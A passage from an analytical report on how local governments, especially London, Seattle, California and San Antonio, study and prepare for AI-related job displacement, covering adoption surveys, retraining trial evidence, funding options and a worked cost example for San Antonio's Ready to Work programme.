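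Rice suggests that fears of layoffs may go beyond the evidence. She cites the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, which found that workers in the most exposed occupations were not losing jobs at a higher rate than those in the least exposed. Firms that adopted AI increased employment by 10 percent over the following two years, but this growth may not be due to AI, since firms that are already growing may be more likely to buy new software. National averages also don't offer much reassurance to a city where a few employers dominate. Rice notes that employment has declined among early-career workers in exposed occupations.

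Rice's most practical suggestion is that cities make sure people starting businesses can easily find information on licences, loans and technical help. Americans filed a record 5.7 million applications to start a business in 2025, and Rice thinks AI has made it easier to start one with little money or staff. Some applicants may be laid-off employees trying to earn a living as freelancers. The information would still be useful to them, but a city that counted every application as economic growth could mistake their job losses for growth.

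The leaders wanted the League to offer materials for local businesses, more meetings of this kind, and advice on using AI responsibly in government. Rice records no request for data on which local jobs are exposed to AI.

### The Conference of Mayors' advice on jobs

The *Mayors AI Playbook* (2026), which the U.S. Conference of Mayors produced with Google, covers ten problems that cities could tackle with AI, from potholes to cyberattacks. One of them is preparing residents for the future of work.

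It recommends offering free or cheap online courses through partnerships with outside organisations, connecting the courses with career counselling and job placement, and favouring qualifications that local employers recognise. Quincy in Massachusetts, Pittsburgh, Dearborn in Michigan, and Boulder in Colorado already provide access to courses that require no degree or experience. Cook County, which includes Chicago, also offers job interview practice with an AI coach.

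The playbook suggests judging a course by the share of graduates who find a job or get a pay rise within six months. That is much more informative than attendance, which Long Beach plans to count. A city should also compare graduates with similar residents who did not take the course, because motivated people often find work without help.

The playbook has no step for finding out which local jobs are exposed to AI or which are likely to grow. It treats the problem mainly as a shortage of digital skills, and it measures success partly by growth in the pool of workers for high-demand technology jobs. Those jobs are among the most exposed to generative AI. If a city trained 500 beginners in basic programming while local firms were cutting entry-level programming jobs, it could meet its enrolment target and still leave most of them without work. The playbook recommends consulting employers, but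 this reduces the risk only if they are candid about their plans.

Google's involvement may partly explain the playbook's emphasis on adoption, since Google sells some of the software in the examples, such as the Gemini tools that Chattanooga gave its staff. But the mayors had asked for examples that were easy to deploy, so they also wanted a guide to using AI.

### Why some places studied their labour market

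The clearest difference between governments that estimated local effects and those that didn't is that the first group already had someone whose job was to analyse the economy. London had GLA Economics, New York had the comptroller's economists, and German states could rely on a national institute. California used its own benefit records and worked with a university lab. Seattle bought the analysis from consultants, which is probably the most realistic option for a city of its size.

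Size matters largely because big governments are more likely to have such offices. A basic exposure estimate isn't expensive. London used scores from a United Nations agency and Seattle used scores from Yale, so each needed only local job counts and someone to do the arithmetic. A small city's job counts would be less reliable, but it could still calculate a rough figure for its wider metropolitan area.

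A mayor's interest has affected what happens to a study more than whether it exists. Khan's warning led to a taskforce in London and wide publicity. In Seattle, Harrell's administration commissioned the exposure estimate. Wilson, who had written at length in May about AI and work, released it without mentioning AI.

Visible layoffs also explain less than one might expect. Seattle argued heatedly in early 2026 about whether it would become "the next Cleveland", a reference to industrial decline, but Formation was already at work by then. In California, well-publicised layoffs helped researchers test the unemployment tracker, but the governor already had strong political reasons to act, including pressure from unions.

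Dependence on one industry may be a stronger motive. New York studied AI because Wall Street pays a large share of its taxes, and Formation's study of Seattle focuses on a few technology companies. In 2025 Karnataka, the Indian state whose capital is the software centre Bengaluru, announced a survey of AI's effect on its technology workforce. Surveyors could ask firms whether they have stopped hiring beginners, but software companies, like the employers that file layoff notices in California, have reason to overstate or play down AI's role. A survey limited to technology workers would also miss the drivers, cooks and shop assistants whose income depends on what those workers spend.

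## What local governments would need if AI spreads faster

Local governments usually need years to set up a retraining programme. Voters in San Antonio, Texas, approved a sales tax for free job training in November 2020, and the city began enrolling people in its Ready to Work programme about a year and a half later. By April 2026, the programme was less than a third of the way to its main goal of placing 15,600 people in jobs by 2030, according to local television station KSAT (2026).

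San Antonio at least had a dedicated tax and a mandate from voters. California's commission spent 22 months on a report with no clear link to any programme. London's taskforce reported within six months of the mayor's warning, but five months later there was no clear public evidence that work on its recommendations had started.

AI agents can improve a great deal before a city's new training program enrols anyone. On the freelance projects in *Remote Labor Index* by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), the best score rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in thirteen months. The new model more than doubled its predecessor's score of 17.9 percent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. A city that voted for a training tax when the index came out and then moved at San Antonio's pace would enrol its first trainees in spring 2027.

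The index covers only projects that a freelancer can do remotely and hand over as finished work. A job also includes attending meetings, deciding what to do next and taking responsibility for mistakes, so 41.3 percent is not the share of remote workers whom AI could replace.

### How quickly firms are adopting AI

Adoption by firms has risen more slowly. In a US Census Bureau survey conducted every two weeks, the share of businesses that had used AI rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to a table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's analysis of the survey. If the share kept rising at that rate, about 8 percentage points a year, half of American businesses would be using AI by about the end of 2029.

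European figures show a similar pattern. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, found that AI use among firms with ten or more employees rose from around 12 percent in late 2023 to around 35 percent in June 2026. The European Union's data portal, data.europa.eu, reports a rise from 7.7 percent of businesses in 2021 to 20 percent in 2025. The surveys use different questions and cover different groups of firms, so their trends are easier to compare than their levels.

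A count of firms understates how many workers are affected, because large employers adopt AI sooner. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI last winter, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated that 40.7 percent of firms with 250 or more employees used AI by October, compared with 21 to 23 percent of those with fewer than 20. If a town had one employer of 500 people that used AI and 99 shops of five people that didn't, only 1 percent of its firms would use AI, but that one firm would employ about half of the town's workers.

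Most firms using AI have not changed much yet. The ONS found that only 10 percent of British firms using AI used it extensively. Among firms using it to improve their operations, 6 percent had cut headcount and 1 percent had increased it. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that in the American survey last winter, 95.7 percent of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment over six months, while 2.3 percent reported an increase and 2.0 percent a decrease. The answers had been almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI.

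### Will capability or organisations set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to improve quickly but argue that people and organisations will change more slowly. Two of them made this case a year earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. In their medical example, clinical trials still take years even if AI finds drugs much faster. On this view a city has time, but they also want institutions to use that time to reform.

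Many heads of AI companies predict that very capable AI will overcome most obstacles to its spread, and that a century of progress could happen in a few years. A city that believed them would expect much of its office work to change before students could graduate from a new college course.

So far the surveys fit the view that AI will spread more slowly. Firms have also predicted their own adoption well. At the start of 2025 about 9 percent of American firms planned to use AI within six months, and actual use at the end of June was in line with that, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Last winter firms expected use to reach 22 percent within six months, and in late July it was 21.8 percent.

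But even if AI spreads slowly to new firms, work may change quickly inside firms that already use it. A company that built its customer service around an older model can usually switch to a better one without a new purchasing process. Fable 5.2 also costs a fifth less to use than its predecessor. The average firm may therefore change slowly while a few large employers change within months. For a city, this would be more like a factory closure than a national trend.

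Unemployment benefits in California last at most 26 weeks. If a city waits until claims rise and then sets up a programme at San Antonio's pace, the first laid-off workers will run out of benefits about a year before the programme enrols anyone. Before claims rise, the city therefore needs information, money, legal powers, and colleges, job centres and employers that can take more people.

### Information

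Information is the cheapest thing to prepare, but cities often depend on others for it. American states hold unemployment claims and employers' wage reports, and private firms sell data on job adverts. Most cities have neither, so they need an agreement with their state, access to the advert data and someone who can analyse both every month. When a university lab already knows the records, as in California, much of the cost is staff time.

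National surveys are a poor substitute for local data. Even a state labour-market office relied on national figures to show which industries had adopted AI, in the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Officials can learn from these figures that finance firms use AI more than construction firms do, but not whether a bank in Charlotte is about to stop hiring.

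The national figures can also change because the survey question changes. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI use "in producing goods or services" and began asking about its use in any business function. Measured adoption jumped from about 10 percent to about 18 percent, so comparing figures from before and after the change would wrongly suggest a boom in AI use. In October 2026, after a presidential order, the question began to refer to "Super Intelligence" instead of AI. That change seems to have had little effect on the figures, since the next two readings were 24.2 and 25.0 percent.

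Firms have been good at predicting their AI adoption six months ahead, so a city could add its own short survey. Twice a year, officials could ask the 50 largest local employers whether they expect to use AI for new tasks and how many beginners they expect to hire. Large firms would probably be the most useful to ask, though the ONS found that they were also the least sure how extensively their staff used AI. Some firms would not answer frankly, but officials could still see a change in the answers before any layoffs appeared in unemployment claims. The municipal leaders who met in September did not ask for this kind of data.

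### Money

A city can use its reserves, a dedicated tax or borrowing to pay for a sudden rise in need. New York's reserves would cover only the mildest of its comptroller's three bad scenarios. Few smaller cities have estimated what they would need.

A dedicated tax makes a training programme more secure, but not completely secure. In July 2026, when San Antonio had a $158 million budget gap, Mayor Gina Ortiz Jones suggested ending the Ready to Work programme early (Sundeen, 2026, *Mayor Jones floats ending Ready to Work early to redirect funds*). She wanted to redirect $100 million. Two days later, Sundeen reported that the city attorney had suggested this might break state law. By the end of the month, at least four council members were opposed, according to Sundeen's interview with the mayor.

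The mayor had a reasonable case if the programme was underperforming, but the timing is a warning for other cities. Training money looks most available for other uses when the budget is short, which is also when layoffs are likely. Rules against diverting the money can also prevent a city from spending it on something more urgent, such as income support. A sales tax also brings in less when people lose their jobs.

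Borrowing could spread the cost over several years, and some economists have hoped that AI would make it cheaper. When a region's economy grows, its government collects more tax and becomes a safer borrower, so investors accept a lower yield (annual return) on its bonds. Research found lower yields in American counties with more AI job ads.

In an OECD working paper, *Artificial intelligence and local debt*, Dougherty and Makridis (2026) looked for the same pattern in Belgium, Canada, Germany, Spain and Sweden. They compared the share of job adverts that mentioned AI skills from 2014 to 2024 with the yields on bonds issued by regions and cities. They had only 152 observations, nine of them Belgian.

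In the simplest comparison, yields were 1.64 percentage points higher where the AI share was one point higher. Most of that disappeared after allowing for differences between countries and between years, leaving a rise of 0.129 points that could be due to chance. The link became stronger again after adding economic conditions such as growth and unemployment. But when each region was compared with itself over time, which removes more of the differences unrelated to AI, yields were slightly lower when the AI share was higher, though this difference was not statistically significant either.

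The OECD paper describes the main pattern as higher yields, but the evidence is too mixed for a treasurer to assume that borrowing costs will rise or fall. The sums are also modest. If yields rose 0.129 percentage points for each percentage-point increase in AI adverts' share of the total, a region that borrowed $1 billion would pay about $1.3 million more a year per point. That share rose only from 0.5 to about 2 percent in the decade the paper covers.

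Dougherty and Makridis give several plausible reasons why the American result might not apply elsewhere. Many European local governments borrow jointly or with a national guarantee, so investors look less closely at each one's economy. In Germany and Spain, regions share part of any extra revenue with others. Retraining and disruption may also come before the gains.

The larger problem for a city worried about displacement is that the paper measures adverts for AI specialists, which show where firms are building or installing AI. A city with many clerks might have few such adverts and still lose tax revenue when a bank elsewhere automates its back office.

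### What the training trials found

The best evidence on retraining comes from sector-based programmes. These pick local industries with vacancies, screen applicants, teach the skills for particular jobs and help with practical problems. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews trials that randomly assigned low-wage workers to a programme or a comparison group. Those offered a place earned 12 to 34 percent more after training, mainly because they moved into better-paid occupations and industries.

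Project QUEST in San Antonio is one of the most successful local training programmes. It trains low-income adults, mostly for health care jobs in the version that researchers tested. In a trial with 410 people, participants earned about $6,000 a year more than the comparison group 9 to 14 years later, according to the evidence review *Project QUEST* (2024). The programme spent an average of $16,244 per participant in 2022 dollars, according to the San Antonio Report, a local news site.

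A larger trial, WorkAdvance, shows how much the results of training depend on the provider. It enrolled 2,564 people, including the comparison groups, at four providers between 2011 and 2013, according to MDRC, the research organisation that evaluated it. The providers spent $5,200 to $6,700 per participant. Per Scholas, which had long experience of this kind of training, produced large and consistent gains. Two newer providers had promising but less consistent results, and St. Nicks Alliance produced no gain.

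These results may not carry over to a wave of office workers who lose their jobs to AI. The trials helped people on low wages move up, whereas a laid-off bookkeeper or software developer may have to take a pay cut whatever course they complete. Providers also screened for applicants who seemed likely to finish, so a city that opened the same course to everyone could expect weaker results.

The trials also cannot show what happens when thousands of trainees look for the same jobs. If 200 people train as medical assistants in a large city, they barely affect anyone else's chances of being hired, but if 5,000 do, many will compete with each other or take jobs that other residents would have had.

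Studies of import competition suggest that areas do not simply recover by themselves. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that American areas exposed to Chinese imports still had lower wages and labour-force participation, and higher unemployment, at least a decade after the shock began. Many displaced people did not move away to find work. In the OECD's study of digital technology, displaced workers also fared badly. AI may affect cities with more diverse economies than the factory towns in the trade studies, which would help, but it could also close off several kinds of office work there at once.

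### From hundreds to tens of thousands

Ready to Work tests whether a city can expand this kind of training, and Project QUEST is one of its four contractors. Estimates before the vote were that it would serve up to 40,000 people in four years. Afterwards, the city planned for 28,000 enrolments and 15,600 job placements.

Funding per person explains part of the change. The tax raised $235.8 million, $86 million more than expected, according to the San Antonio Report. The expected revenue was therefore about $150 million, or $3,750 for each of 40,000 people, less than a quarter of what Project QUEST spent per person. With the higher revenue and lower target, the city has about $8,400 for each enrolment, still half of Project QUEST's figure. The programme's director, Mike Ramsey, said higher labour costs at the contractors had used up the extra revenue.

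By May 2026, more than 6,800 people had completed training through San Antonio's Ready to Work programme and just over 5,000 had found a job that met its standards, according to Axios' *Ready to Work is eyeing AI training for San Antonio* (2026). That is a respectable rate for people who finish, but without a comparison group, it doesn't show how many would have found similar work anyway.

Employers also limited the programme's growth. Ramsey said some had not had the vacancies they expected. The city also cut a scheme that paid employers to train new staff on the job because few used it, according to a San Antonio Report article on the budget, and participants took an average of 76 days to find a job. This happened without a large wave of AI layoffs. If employers were also using AI to avoid hiring, a city might be able to pay for more training places than there were jobs for trainees.

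### A worked example for San Antonio

If AI displaced 10,000 San Antonio workers in one year and 58 percent of them claimed unemployment benefits, the rate after AI-related layoffs in California's study, there would be 5,800 claimants. If half of them wanted training and qualified for it, 2,900 people would need a place. The one-half share is an assumption, and a generous living allowance could raise it considerably.

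San Antonio's council approved $42.9 million for the fourth year of Ready to Work, according to the city's *City Council Approves San Antonio Ready to Work $42.9M Budget*. The table compares that budget with the cost of 2,900 places at three prices.

| Price based on | Cost per person | Cost of 2,900 places | Share of annual budget (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance, upper end | $6,700 | $19.4 million | 45 |
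| Ready to Work, as planned | $8,400 | $24.4 million | 57 |
| Project QUEST | $16,244 | $47.1 million | 110 |

The WorkAdvance price is more than a decade old and would be higher today. Since the existing budget already pays for other residents, even the cheapest version would require new money or leave fewer places for the low-wage workers the tax was meant to help. Training all 10,000 people at Project QUEST's price would cost $162 million, nearly four years of the budget.

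Few of the 10,000 would get a job this way. San Antonio's plan assumed that 56 percent of the people it enrolled would get approved jobs, which would be about 1,600 of the 2,900. Many of the others would find work without the programme, but some would need money to live on while they looked, which a training budget does not cover.

A shortage of training places could limit cities more than a shortage of money. Mark Elliott, who led the study of Project QUEST, said that "only five or six organizations" in the country had shown significant earnings gains in an evaluation that rigorous. An experienced provider can't hire and train hundreds of instructors in a few weeks, and the WorkAdvance results suggest that a city that signed up inexperienced providers would risk paying for courses that don't raise earnings. The $100 million that Mayor Jones wanted to redirect would pay for about 6,150 places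 at Project QUEST's price, but only if there were enough instructors and clinical placements.

### Powers that cities do not have

Only national governments can run large deficits for several years to support demand across the economy, or tax AI companies wherever their profits arise. In Britain the national government also controls unemployment benefits. A city can ask for more powers, as London did, but it can't count on getting those powers before it needs them.

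Retraining can also lose money for a city even when it benefits society, so London asked to keep part of the savings when it gets people into work. If a Project QUEST participant spent half of the extra $6,000 in annual earnings on taxable goods, San Antonio's one-eighth-cent sales tax would collect $3.75 a year.

Extra national funding does not help immediately if local institutions are unprepared. On 1 July 2026 the US government opened Pell Grants, its main grants for low-income students, to short job-training courses. By then only 12 states had worked out how colleges could apply, and many courses struggled to meet the requirements (Nadworny, 2026, *Federal money for workforce training begins, but few programs qualify*). Getting a college's courses approved in advance takes a state little more than staff time. In the San Antonio example, federal grants could then pay for some of the 2,900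 places.

### The case against planning locally

Preparing local colleges and job centres is worthwhile even though cities have little influence over unemployment. In the worked example, even a well-funded city programme might place only about one in six of the displaced workers, and it would create no vacancies. A national government could support incomes and demand for all of them, but its programmes would still rely on local colleges and job centres. The first weeks of the Pell Grant expansion show what can happen when these aren't ready. Cities do, however, have good reason not to promise that they can prevent unemployment.

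Another objection is that places compete with each other. If a subsidy brings an AI company to New York instead of Boston, New York gains jobs and the country may gain none. If Seattle loses 10,000 technology workers to neighbouring Bellevue, Seattle loses tax revenue but most of the workers keep their jobs. Tax breaks are therefore harder to justify than spending on training or data. Trained residents can move away too, which weakens the case for a single city paying for training. Neighbouring councils could share the cost, since many of their residents already work across the boundary, as between Thuringia and Bavaria.

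The most serious objection to city training programs is that they may prepare people for jobs that AI then changes. Employment in computer systems design and related fields has fallen 5 percent since ChatGPT's release, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas report cited by Axios, and a city writing a training plan in 2020 would have had good reason to include programming. Health care looks safer, but its businesses use AI slightly more than the American average, at 27.6 percent compared with 24.6 percent in early October, although nursing homes use it at about half the rate of doctors' offices. Project QUEST's long-term gains came from people who trained before generative AI existed.

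Ready to Work has considered teaching its participants to use AI, which Ramsey thinks would move them up employers' hiring lists. It might for a few hundred trainees, but if thousands of applicants had the same training, it would no longer distinguish one from another. Axios describes jobs in the skilled trades and advanced manufacturing as in demand and hard to fill in San Antonio. Training for those jobs may be a better choice for some people, as long as the city confirms that employers have vacancies. A laid-off office worker in their fifties might reasonably prefer job-search help and some income to a welding course.

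Cities can reduce this risk by committing less money to training for any one occupation. They could buy training places one year at a time, pay providers partly according to whether graduates have better-paid work a year later, and drop courses when local employers stop hiring. Providers would want a higher price for such uncertain contracts. They might also turn away older workers and others who are harder to place in jobs, so a city would need to pay more for training them.

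A city could also prepare for a sudden increase in demand for training without permanently running a large programme. It could agree a price now with one or two experienced providers for 500 extra places, choose the courses only when workers need them, and pay a small annual fee to keep instructors and classrooms available. At Project QUEST's price, using all 500 places would cost about $8.1 million. That would meet only a sixth of the need in the worked example, but people could start within months instead of waiting a year and a half.
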